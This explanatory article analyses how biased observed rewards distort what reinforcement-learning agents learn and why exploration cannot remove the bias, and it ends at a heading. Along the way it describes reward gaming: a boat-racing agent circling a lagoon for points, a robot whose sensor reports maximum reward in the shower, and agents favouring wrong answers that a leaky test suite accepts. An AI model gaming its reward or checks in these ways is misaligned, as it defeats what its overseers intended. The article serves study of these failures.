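# Reward bias in reinforcement learning from observed data, and why standard exploration does not correct it

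## What does it mean for an observed reward to be biased?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action, the agent receives a number, called the reward, and it gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Programs have learned to play Atari games this way, and developers also use it to fine-tune language models.

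Observed rewards come from sources such as sensors, customer ratings, supervisors and scoring code, all of which make mistakes. If the errors scatter evenly around the correct value, the agent can average them out by collecting more data. The reward is biased if the errors for a particular action or situation lean in one direction. The average then settles on a wrong value, and more data only makes the estimate of that wrong value more precise. Standard exploration, in which an agent tries more of the options it knows too little about, mostly doesn't correct this bias, for reasons that depend on where the bias comes from.

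### States, actions and Q-values

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes the current state s of its environment and takes an action a. It receives a reward r(s,a), and the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a). ("Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier.) A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state, possibly with some randomness. The agent's task is to find the policy with the largest expected value of

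r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of its value a reward keeps for each step of delay.

The Q-value of an action a in a state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes a now and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy, the Q-values obey the Bellman equation:

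Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

An action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best the agent can do from the next state, averaged over the possible next states. Once the agent has the Q-values, it needs only these values to choose its actions, because it takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with three cells in a column, an exit above the top cell and a goal below the bottom one. The agent can move up or down. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the bottom cell, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the top cell. Moving up from the middle cell is worth about 0.73, because coming back adds two steps. With γ = 0, only the final step into the goal has any value. With γ = 1, both moves from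 the middle cell are worth 1, so the Q-values do not favor the shorter route.

An agent normally knows neither the reward function nor the transition probabilities, so it can't just solve the Bellman equation. Q-learning, which Watkins and Dayan analysed in 1992, estimates the Q-values from experience. In its simplest, "tabular" form the agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, and after each step it changes one entry:

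Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ R + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Here R is the reward just received, and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1. The new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a new estimate, which is R plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current table. All other entries stay the same.

In Murphy's column, with α = 1 and a table of zeros, the first run to reach the goal changes only the entry for moving down from the bottom cell, which becomes 1. The next run puts 0.9 in the middle cell, and the one after that puts 0.81 in the top cell. Value spreads backwards from the reward one step per run, and a wrong reward at the goal would spread the same way. The table converges on the correct Q-values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

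### What exploration is for

An agent that always takes the action with the highest entry may never satisfy that condition. Suppose a good action goes badly on its first try. Its entry drops, a mediocre action now looks better, and the agent never tries the good one again. The textbook section *13.5 Exploration and Exploitation* explains that an agent only gets good estimates for actions it has tried many times, so it must sometimes take actions that look inferior.

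Common exploration rules include ε-greedy and softmax. Under ε-greedy exploration, the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. Softmax exploration, also called Boltzmann exploration, makes the probability of each action proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value and τ is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly uniform, and a low one makes it nearly greedy. At a temperature of 1, the agent picks an action with a Q value 2 lower than another's about 14% as often.

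The two rules behave differently when the actions' estimates are close. In Murphy's comparison, two actions have estimates of 4.9 and 5.1. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes the action with the lower estimate 5% of the time, while a softmax agent with τ = 1 takes it 45% of the time. If the estimates are 1 and 9, the ε-greedy agent still takes it 5% of the time, but the softmax agent almost never does.

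Unlike these two rules, the upper confidence bound method tracks how often the agent has tried each action. The agent adds a bonus to each action's estimate and takes the action with the highest total. In the simplest version, the bonus is c/√N(a), where N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a and c is a constant. A rarely tried action gets a large bonus, so the agent keeps returning to it until the action turns out to be good or the bonus becomes too small to affect the choice.

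All of these rules address a shortage of tries, and they assume that each try gives unbiased information about the reward.

### Noise and bias

To drop that assumption, separate the reward the agent is meant to maximise from the number it receives:

R = r(s,a) + ε

Here r(s,a) is the true reward, R is the observed reward and ε is the measurement error. (This ε is unrelated to the one in "ε-greedy".) The error can vary even when the state and action are the same, so bias is defined by its average, b(s,a) = E[ε | s,a]. If b(s,a) is zero for every state and action, the error is random noise; wherever it isn't zero, the reward is biased. Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, point out that standard methods assume the average error is zero, and need this to be true for the agent's policy to converge to the best one.

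For example, an agent in a single state can choose between two actions, A and B, whose true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, so it should choose A. Every observed reward has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, much larger than the 0.2 difference between the true rewards. Measurements of B, but not A, are also 0.5 too high on average, so the observed rewards average 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B. If the agent tries each action n times and compares the averages, its chance of correctly ranking A first is as follows.

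| Tries of each action | Noise only | Noise, and a bias of 0.5 on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67% | 25% |
| 100 | 92% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | practically zero |

With noise alone, data rescues the agent. With the bias, the agent does best when it knows least, because after ten tries it still has one chance in four of getting the right answer by luck. (Had the measurement inflated both actions by 0.5, the ranking here would have survived.)

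Epidemiologists make the same distinction between systematic and random error. The European guidance document *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* defines systematic error as error that would remain in an infinitely large study, whereas random error shrinks as the study grows. Luijendijk, Page and colleagues (2020) write in *Assessing risk of bias* that random error in the outcome of a clinical trial lowers the trial's statistical power and widens the confidence interval but causes no bias.

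The split also appears in an error bound from *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026), where a learner infers a reward function from people's preferences between courses of action. The learner sees only part of the state, so it has to work with a belief about the rest. Up to constants, the bound is the sum of three terms: 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons; a term proportional to the error in the learner's belief; and a term from regularisation, a penalty that keeps the estimate from growing too large. More comparisons shrink the 1/√N term but do not change the belief term.

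Maximisation bias is a different problem from reward bias, and noise alone can produce it. Q-learning takes a maximum over estimates, and the largest of several noisy estimates is on average at least as large as the largest of their true values. Murphy gives the example of a state with many actions whose rewards each have a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Some action will have had a lucky run, so the state appears to have a positive value when it doesn't. Double Q-learning addresses this by using one table to select the action and another to value it. In the tabular case, maximisation bias fades as the tries accumulate, but reward bias does not.

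### Where the bias comes from

The clearest source of bias is a faulty sensor. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) imagine a house robot that stands in the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor and makes it report the maximum reward. They describe such faults with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the observed one. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and in the shower the function turns every true reward into 1. If the true reward there is 0, the bias is 1, the largest possible. Everitt and colleagues rejected the convenient assumption that true and observed rewards never differ by more than some small amount, because all of their examples violate it.

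One of those examples involves no broken hardware. In 2016, Amodei and Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game, and it found a small lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, scoring well while it lost every race. The game counted the points correctly, but the points didn't measure progress along the track, which was what the designers wanted. If that progress is the true reward, this is reward bias too.

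Another source of bias is unrecorded harm. Li and colleagues describe a food-delivery platform deciding how strongly to tie its riders' pay to performance. The platform can observe delivery times, short-term profit and customer ratings. If it leaves out harm to riders' safety and other side effects that reduce long-run profit, the observed reward of tying pay strongly to performance is higher than the true reward.

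People can also game the measure. Riders whose pay depends heavily on ratings may press customers for good ones. The customers comply but remain dissatisfied, and perhaps use the platform less afterward. The platform's action here is the strength of the incentive. A stronger incentive gives riders more to gain by pressing customers, so the size of the error in the ratings depends directly on the action. This also makes the example useful for studying what happens when a manager keeps revising the scheme based on its results.

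Whoever assesses the platform's scheme may also benefit from its success and make the data look better than they are. Bias can arise without dishonesty, too. Luijendijk and colleagues describe the equivalent in clinical trials, where an assessor who knows which patients received the new treatment and has high hopes for it may record a more favourable outcome.

The remaining source of bias is a hidden cause of both the action and the outcome. For example, severe illness can make a doctor more likely to prescribe a conventional antipsychotic drug and also raise the patient's risk of death. Deaths can then be more common in the records among patients who received the drug, even if the drug has no effect on the risk of death.

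### Endogeneity, and why the word is not enough

Economists have one term, endogeneity, for the trouble in nearly all of these cases. In a regression, an analyst explains an outcome by some explanatory variables plus an error, and the estimates are right only if the error is uncorrelated with those variables. When it is correlated, the variables are endogenous. Say that each extra unit of incentive truly earns the platform 2, and that pressed customers inflate the measured result by another 0.5 per unit. The regression will then give 2.5, however many months of data go into it. In reinforcement learning the explanatory variables are the state and the action, so endogeneity means that the error moves with one or both of them. (A bias of exactly the same size everywhere wouldn't count, since a constant cannot correlate with anything.)

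The term is useful because economists have worked for decades on remedies for the problem it names. But it covers both errors in measuring the result and errors caused by how someone chose the action, and randomisation affects these two kinds of error very differently.

Medical trials show the difference most clearly. If a coin flip decides who gets the drug, severity cannot influence the decision, and both groups are equally sick on average. Luijendijk and colleagues list randomisation as the way to avoid bias from a common cause. Randomisation does not remove the bias from the hopeful assessor, so trials also rely on blinding, which keeps the assessor from knowing who received which treatment.

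Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 4*, describes an experiment that gives the wrong answer despite flawless randomisation. An experimenter randomly assigns people to read a claim from either a scientific or a religious authority and asks how credible they find it. Suppose that the source doesn't affect what they believe, but that they want to look good to investigators they assume are irreligious. They will overstate their trust in the scientist and understate their trust in the religious authority, so the experiment will find an effect where none exists. The bias arises because the treatment changes the measurement error. Bulbulia notes that this is not confounding, because the treatment and outcome have no common cause.

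Exploration randomises some of the agent's actions, so the same division applies to it. The broken sensor, the missing cost, the pressed customers and the hopeful assessor all act through the measurement. In those cases b(s,a) comes from how the reward reaches the agent, so it stays the same however the action was chosen. For example, the robot's sensor short-circuits in the shower even if the robot went in at random.

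A hidden cause biases the observed reward by influencing which action is chosen. Severity inflates the average error for the drug only because doctors, who can see severity, give the drug to sicker patients. If a coin flip decided who got the drug, that part of the error would average out to zero. Even without random choice, hidden causes pose little risk to an agent that picks its own actions using only the states it records, because nothing outside the record influences its choices. They become a problem when the agent learns from a log of other people's decisions. Q-learning allows this because its update needs only a state, an action, a reward and a next state, from any source.

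## How does a biased reward distort the values and the policy an agent learns?

Q-learning still converges when rewards are biased, much as it would on clean data, but it converges to the Q-values that are optimal for the biased rewards rather than the true ones.

To see this, average the update over many visits to the same state and action. The observed reward averages r(s,a) + b(s,a), so the entry stops drifting only when

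Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + b(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

This is the Bellman equation of a task with the same states, actions and transitions, but with r + b as its reward. Watkins and Dayan's convergence result applies to this task too, so the agent learns the correct Q-values, and then the best policy, for r + b instead of r. Methods that adjust a policy's action probabilities directly have the same problem, because they increase the average observed reward, which is also r + b.

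*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning Under Adversarial Manipulations on Cost Signals* (2019) considers an attacker who falsifies the agent's costs (a cost is a negative reward). It proves that if the false cost for each state and action stays the same throughout training, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the solution of the Bellman equation with the false costs. The result depends on this consistency, because if a sensor's fault changes during training, the solution that Q-learning is approaching can change too.

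### Two loops

Suppose an agent can enter one of two loops and stay there forever. Loop A gives a true reward of 1.0 per step and loop B gives 0.9, but a faulty sensor records B's reward as 1.1. With γ = 0.95, a constant reward of x per step has a value of x/(1 − 0.95), or 20x.

| | True reward per step | Recorded reward per step | True value | Learned value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loop A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20 | 20 |
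| Loop B | 0.9 | 1.1 | 18 | 22 |

The agent chooses B, expecting 22 but getting 18, when it could have had 20. It can never detect the mistake from its own records, because the sensor keeps recording 1.1 per step, as the learned value predicts. The error of 0.2 in the reward becomes an error of 4 in the value because it recurs at every step.

The error also spreads to earlier states. Suppose a corridor leads only to B, and every step in it has zero reward and a perfectly working sensor. A state k steps before B then has a true value of 18 × 0.95^k and a learned value of 22 × 0.95^k, so its error is 4 × 0.95^k.

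| Steps before B | True value | Learned value | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 17.0 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 10.8 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 7.9 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Suppose a side door ten steps before B leads to a correctly measured reward of 12. The agent should take the door, because continuing to B is worth only 10.8. It continues anyway, because it estimates that value as 13.2. An engineer who noticed this bad decision and checked the rewards on both sides of the door would find nothing wrong with them, because the error is ten steps away, at B.

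(States from which the agent can reach either loop inherit less. One step before a fork between A and B, the best true option is worth 20 × 0.95² and the best learned option 22 × 0.95², so the error there starts from 2 instead of 4. The correct value of A puts a floor under what the state is really worth.)

At γ = 0.95 the inherited error halves about every 13.5 steps. At γ = 0.99 the same faulty sensor produces an error of 20 in the value of B, and the inherited error takes about 69 steps to halve. The less an agent discounts future rewards, the larger the value errors from a persistent bias and the further they spread.

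### How large can the damage be?

The example generalises to two bounds, one on the values and one on the policy.

Write Q for the correct Q-values and Q̃ for the ones the agent learns from r + b. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

Q̃(s,a) − Q(s,a) = b(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q̃(s′,a′) − max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Let D be the largest gap between Q̃ and Q anywhere in the table. If no entry differs by more than D, the two maxima can't differ by more than D either. The right-hand side is therefore at most max|b| + γD in size. This holds for every entry, including the one with the largest gap, so D ≤ max|b| + γD, and

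largest error in a Q-value ≤ max|b| / (1 − γ)

In the loops this is 0.2/0.05 = 4, which equals the error in B's value. *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls the same result for falsified costs "No Butterfly Effect": an attacker who makes only a small change to the costs cannot cause a large change in the learned values. With γ = 0.99, though, the change in the values can still be a hundred times the change in the costs.

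*Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards* (2024) proves that an attacker who corrupts only a small fraction of the rewards can push the learned Q-values arbitrarily far from the correct ones. This is consistent with the analysis above, because the bias depends on the size of the false readings as well as their frequency. If the sensor in loop B reads correctly 99% of the time and shows 20.9 the rest of the time, its average is still 1.1, and the agent learns the same 22. Larger false readings at the same frequency would produce a larger b. In *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026), the attacker can also falsify the recorded next state, which can cause a large error in a single update. If a log wrongly shows the agent entering loop A when it really entered a dead end worth nothing, the update's target is too high by 0.95 × 20 = 19.

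The bound on the policy needs a different argument. For any policy, the value under r + b is its true value plus the discounted sum of the biases it meets along the way. Call the true value V and the sum of biases B. The learned policy is the best one for r + b, so it scores at least as well on that measure as the truly best policy does:

V(learned) + B(learned) ≥ V(best) + B(best)

Rearranging gives

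V(best) − V(learned) ≤ B(learned) − B(best) ≤ (max b − min b) / (1 − γ)

The last step holds because a discounted sum of biases lies between min b/(1 − γ) and max b/(1 − γ). So the true loss can't exceed the extra bias that the learned policy collects. In the loops the bound is again 4, and the actual loss is 2. If B's true reward were 0.81, with the same bias of 0.2, the sensor would record 1.01, the agent would still choose B, and the loss would be 3.8.

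*An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, by Singh and Yee, gives an older and more general bound. If every Q-value is within e of the correct one, an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value loses at most 2e/(1 − γ). With e = 4, this formula gives a maximum loss of 160 for the loops, where no policy is worth more than 20. The bound has to cover every possible pattern of errors in the Q-values, including errors that mislead the agent again at each step. Errors from a biased reward all come from one consistent reward function, and the direct argument uses this fact.

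### Biases that leave the best policy unchanged

The policy bound depends on max b − min b, so a constant bias does not make the learned policy worse. If a task never ends and every reward is too high by c, every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ) and the ranking of actions does not change.

A constant shift in the rewards leaves the best policy unchanged, but *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) found that it makes standard methods learn much worse. One of the paper's examples has three states in a ring, with a reward of 3 on one move and 0 on the other two. At γ = 0.99 the three values are about 101, 99 and 100. A constant bias of 10 would raise all of them by 1,000, but the differences that matter for choosing actions would still be about 1. An agent whose value estimates start at zero has to learn that offset separately for each one, and small errors in the offset easily hide the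 differences. The paper's remedy is to subtract a running estimate of the average reward before each update. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) found that a version of this completely removed the harm from a large common offset.

A constant bias can change which policy is best if episodes vary in length. Suppose an agent can finish a task in one step for a true reward of 1, or wander forever for a true reward of 0 per step. The bias adds 0.2 to every recorded reward, and γ = 0.95. Finishing now earns 1.2 and ends the episode, while wandering forever has a discounted return of 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4, so the agent never finishes. The policy bound still holds because the bias wasn't constant over all time steps, since it was 0.2 during the episode and 0 after it.

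Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, found this problem in imitation learning, where an agent's reward comes from a classifier that judges whether its behaviour looks like an expert's. One common formula for that reward can never be negative, so it rewards the agent for staying alive. They describe an expert who goes from a first state to a second and then to the goal. The classifier's reward is about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the last and nearly 0 for stepping back from the second state to the first, which the expert never does. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77, but a route that steps back once and repeats the first move earns 1.06, so the agent learns to delay reaching the goal. Another common formula is never positive, so it encourages agents to end the episode early, even in tasks where they should survive as long as possible.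 Kostrikov and colleagues propose treating the end of an episode as a state with its own learned reward.

This sort of bias can also make a method look better than it is. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair in which the agent can either end the episode or keep moving between two states. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other. An algorithm that always assigns negative rewards will do well on the second task and badly on the first, so a researcher who ran only the second would think it worked.

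Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is harmless too, even though the resulting bias may be huge. More surprisingly, so is a whole family of errors that differ from state to state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide an agent towards its goal. They showed that the best policy survives if the addition for a move from s to s′ has the form

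F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the "potential", is any function that assigns a number to each state. Klassen (2016), in slides on the paper, gives the proof. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation, and what remains is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward, with Q(s,a) − Φ(s) as its solution. Every action in a state drops by the same amount, so the best action is still the best.

Another way to see it is to add up the extra rewards along any path that starts at s₀:

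γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) + …

The shaping terms all cancel except −Φ(s₀), which the agent can't influence because it is already in s₀. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with Φ added to its initial Q-values.

A measurement error of this form gives credit at the wrong time. For example, a shop's system might record a sale when the customer orders instead of when the customer pays, discount it for the wait, and subtract the amount again if the order falls through. The individual rewards are wrong, but the error doesn't favor any policy over another.

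An added reward for progress must be taken back when the agent reverses that progress. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 per step and earns 100 at the goal. If each step in the right direction earns an extra 3, a step forward gains 2 and a step back loses 1. Going back and forth then gains 1 each time, and with no discounting the agent can do it forever. Under a potential, the step back would lose 4, so going back and forth would no longer produce a gain. Randløv and Alstrøm encountered this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

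Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Apart from positive scaling and potential-based shaping, any change to the reward may make the best policy worse in some task, unless one assumes something more about the task. For a single known task the safe set is larger. If the sensor had recorded loop B at 0.95 instead of 1.1, the agent would still have chosen A. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, characterise this set exactly. A changed reward R′ leaves the best policies unchanged if and only if there is some function Ψ of the state with

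E[ R′ + γΨ(s′) ] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality for the truly best actions and no others. Ψ acts as the new value function. The catch is that checking the condition requires knowing which actions are truly best, and someone who knew that wouldn't need the agent to learn it.

Reward errors that are harmless in one environment can also become harmful in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two next states with equal probability, and the sensor reads 1 too high in the first and 1 too low in the second, so the errors average to zero. If the agent moves to an environment where the first state follows 90% of the time, the same sensor overstates the action's average reward by 0.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that gives perfect Q-values in the original environment can assign any average reward in the new one to actions whose transition probabilities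 have changed.

The raw size of b is therefore a poor measure for comparing two reward functions. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC, which ignores shaping and positive scaling, and proves that regret (the true reward lost compared with the best policy) is bounded above by a function of this distance.

### Right-or-wrong rewards that flip at fixed rates

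Many rewards have only two values: 1 if a program passes its tests, say, and 0 if it fails. Let the true positive rate, TPR, be the chance that a truly right result gets a 1, and let the false positive rate, FPR, be the chance that a wrong result gets a 1. If an action succeeds with true probability p, its average observed reward is

TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, actions that truly succeed 50% and 60% of the time have average observed rewards of 0.55 and 0.62. These averages are too high by 0.05 and 0.02, but the better action still ranks first. The average observed reward equals the FPR plus (TPR − FPR) times the true success rate, so the ranking is preserved as long as TPR exceeds FPR. If the two are equal, every action has the same average observed reward. If FPR is larger, the ranking reverses and the agent learns to prefer actions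 that succeed less often.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same three cases for language models that train on pass-or-fail marks. In their model, the sign of TPR − FPR, known as Youden's index or J, determines whether wrong answers die out, drift or take over. A low positive J only slows the learning. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, prove that an agent which knows the error rates and corrects for them needs up to about 1/J² times as many samples, which is about twice as many for a J of 0.7 and a hundred times as many for a J of 0.1.

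In a task with many steps, the agent collects the constant FPR term at every step, so the warning about episodes of different lengths also applies here.

The bigger weakness is the assumption that errors occur at fixed rates. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of verifier errors, notes that the formula holds only if errors depend solely on whether the result is right. Suppose the marker accepts 20% of wrong answers overall, but always accepts wrong answers of one type. An answer of that type earns 1.0 on average, while a correct answer earns 0.9. J is still high, at 0.7, but the agent prefers that type of wrong answer.

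Real errors do cluster like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that let some bad programs through, and found that close to half of the reward they wrongly gave went to real bugs, concentrated on tasks that one could identify in advance. A respectable average error rate is therefore little evidence that the ranking holds on those tasks.

### Errors that spread through shared features

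When an agent stores its Q-values in a table, a biased reward directly changes only the entry for its own state-action pair. Other entries become wrong only if the agent can get from them to the biased pair. Most practical agents have far too many states for a table, so they estimate Q-values from features, and a biased reward can then distort the values of state-action pairs from which the agent can never reach the biased one.

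In the linear version, φ(s,a) is a list of features, θ is a list of weights, and the estimated Q-value is their weighted sum, φ(s,a)ᵀθ. After each step the agent adjusts all the weights at once, in proportion to the features that were present. If the process converges, it converges where the adjustments average to zero:

E[ ( R + γ · max over a′ of φ(s′,a′)ᵀθ − φ(s,a)ᵀθ ) · φ(s,a) ] = 0

Li and colleagues substitute R = r + ε, which separates out an extra term, E[εφ(s,a)], the average product of the measurement error and the features. When this term isn't zero, it shifts the weights, and with them the estimated value of every state-action pair that uses those weights.

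In the food-delivery example, suppose the platform has three incentive levels, 0, 1 and 2, and γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counts. The true rewards are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the platform should use no incentive. Riders press customers for good ratings only at level 2, which inflates the recorded reward there by 0.6. The agent's features are a constant and the incentive level, so it fits a straight line, which would fit the true rewards perfectly. If the agent tries the three levels equally often, it learns the following.

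| Incentive level | True reward | Average recorded reward | Value learned by a table | Value learned by a line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Both agents choose level 2. Suppose the platform then hears about the pressed customers and bans level 2 without retraining the agents. The agent with the table correctly goes back to level 0. The agent with the line picks level 1 over level 0, although the platform measured both correctly, because the false readings at level 2 have tilted the whole line upwards.

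Sharing features can occasionally help. If the errors at the three levels were +0.1, −0.2 and +0.1, the extra term would be zero and the line would be exactly right, because no straight line can follow that pattern. A table would have reproduced all three errors. There's no reason to expect real measurement errors to cancel like this, and the effect of pressed customers grows with the incentive, which is close to the worst case for a line. Neural networks also share features, in ways that are much harder to write down.

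Li and colleagues note that the linear method can diverge even when the rewards are correct. Guarantees of convergence require the agent to gather its data with a policy already close to the best one, unless γ is small.

When values are estimated from shared features, their errors depend on how often the agent tries each action, because E[εφ(s,a)] is an average over the state-action pairs it visits. With a table, these frequencies don't matter as long as the agent keeps trying every action. When the agent tries the three incentive levels equally often, the line's errors are −0.1, +0.2 and +0.5. If it comes to use level 2 for 90% of its tries and splits the rest evenly between the other two, the errors grow to about −0.12, +0.24 and +0.59.

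## Why does more exploration not remove the bias?

More exploration does not remove reward bias because it only makes up for a shortage of tries. Each try gives the agent the sum of the true reward and an error, and nothing in the data separates the two, so the agent could try every action a billion times and still not be able to determine the true reward.

Economists and statisticians describe this as a failure of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it, and observed rewards alone do not identify the true reward. Li and colleagues make the same point about exploration: if the rewards are biased, so is whatever the agent learns by exploring. (Bias from a hidden cause of the action is the exception, because random choices remove it.)

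### What each exploration rule does with a biased reward

In the earlier example, the agent chooses between A and B. Their true rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, but their observed rewards average 1.0 and 1.3. As the agent tries B, it can put a 95% confidence interval around B's average observed reward.

| Tries of B | Typical 95% interval | Chance that the interval contains the true 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
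| 10 | 0.68 to 1.92 | 65% |
| 100 | 1.10 to 1.50 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.24 to 1.36 | practically zero |

The interval is correct for the observed reward, because it contains 1.3 in 95% of cases at every sample size. After ten tries it often contains the true reward too, but only because it is so wide.

An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 takes B 95% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.81 per step. With unbiased rewards it would earn 0.99. Raising ε to 1 makes the two actions equally likely, and the agent then earns 0.9. It earns more only because it ignores its estimates, which are still 1.0 for A and 1.3 for B, and it goes back to favoring B as soon as it uses them.

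With softmax exploration, too, the agent earns more the less it relies on what it has learned. At a temperature of 1, it picks B 57% of the time and earns 0.89, while at 0.1 it picks B 95% of the time and earns 0.81.

Under the upper confidence bound method, the bonus on B shrinks towards zero as the agent keeps taking B, so B's total approaches 1.3. The agent returns to A only while 1.0 + c/√N(A) is larger than 1.3. With c = 2, the agent stops returning to A after about 45 tries, if A's average is close to 1.0 by then. Doubling c makes the agent try A four times as often before it stops, but it still wrongly settles on B.

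In Thompson sampling, another common rule, the agent keeps a probability distribution for each action's average reward, draws one value from each, and takes the action with the highest draw. After 1,000 tries of each action, nearly all draws for A would be within 0.1 of 1.0 and nearly all draws for B within 0.1 of 1.3, so the agent would almost never pick A.

A cleverer rule wouldn't help. Suppose that in a second world, B really is worth 1.3 and the measurements are unbiased. The agent's observations have exactly the same distribution in both worlds, so any rule that chooses actions from observations will behave the same way in both, even though the right choice is A in the first world and B in the second.

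### Two worlds with identical observations

Everitt and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem. In their model, the corrupt reward Markov decision process, an agent in a state s with true reward r(s) observes

R(s) = C_s(r(s))

where C_s is the corruption function for that state. Rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1. The agent always knows which state it is in, and neither the true rewards nor the faults change over time.

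Everitt and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem is about an agent's worst-case regret, since the agent doesn't know which environment it is in. Worst-case regret is the agent's largest regret over t steps in any environment of a given class. If the class includes every possible true reward function and every possible corruption function, then every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

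The proof pairs each world with a mirror world. Take any true reward function r and any corruption function C, and define

r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s)

C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x)

In the mirror world, good states are bad and bad states are good, but the new corruption function reverses the rewards again before it applies the original fault. The agent in the mirror world therefore observes

C⁻_s(r⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = C_s(r(s))

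which is exactly what it observes in the original world. The transitions are also the same. So any policy, including one that explores forever, produces the same states and actions with the same probabilities in both worlds.

At every step, the true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1. If a policy earns G over t steps in the original world, it earns t − G in the mirror world. Let M be the most that any policy can earn in the original world, and let m be the least. The policy that earns least in the original world earns most in the mirror world, where it gets t − m. The regrets of our policy are then

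original world: M − G

mirror world: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

These add up to M − m whatever the policy does, so at least one is (M − m)/2 or more. The difference M − m is the largest regret any policy could have in the original world. Choosing the original world to be the one in the class with the largest M − m completes the proof.

For example, suppose a robot can bake cakes in the kitchen or stand in the shower, and it observes a reward of 0.4 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. If the sensor works, those are the true rewards. In the mirror world, the sensor shows 1 minus the true reward, so the true rewards are 0.6 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower. A robot that spends a fraction p of its time in the shower loses 0.6 × (1 − p) per step in the first world and 0.6 × p in the second. If it splits its time evenly, it loses 0.3 per step in either world, and it can't guarantee a smaller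 loss.

The theorem shows that an agent can't do well in general unless its designers assume something about the faults. Everitt and colleagues find this unsurprising, because a class that includes every possible fault, even one as far-fetched as a sensor that reverses every reward, leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one.

### Why repeat visits never expose the fault

An agent can normally observe a state's reward only while it is in that state. Everitt and colleagues call such states self-observing. If the sensor always shows 1 in the shower, the agent's estimate for the shower approaches 1, every later reading there agrees with the estimate, and readings in the kitchen don't affect it. A reading that is too low also persists, because each return to that state produces the same low number.

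In one of their examples there are two states, and each has a true reward of either 0 or 1. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second, and it knows that at most one of these readings is wrong. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, or 0 and 0, or 1 and 1, and no number of further visits will narrow this down. (Observing a state's reward from other states can sometimes settle the matter.)

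The ambiguity is harmless here only because the second state is at least as good as the first in all three cases. If both readings can be wrong, the true rewards could also be 1 for the first state and 0 for the second. An agent that goes to the second state would then stay in the worse state forever.

### Why it is not enough for the agent to know about the faults

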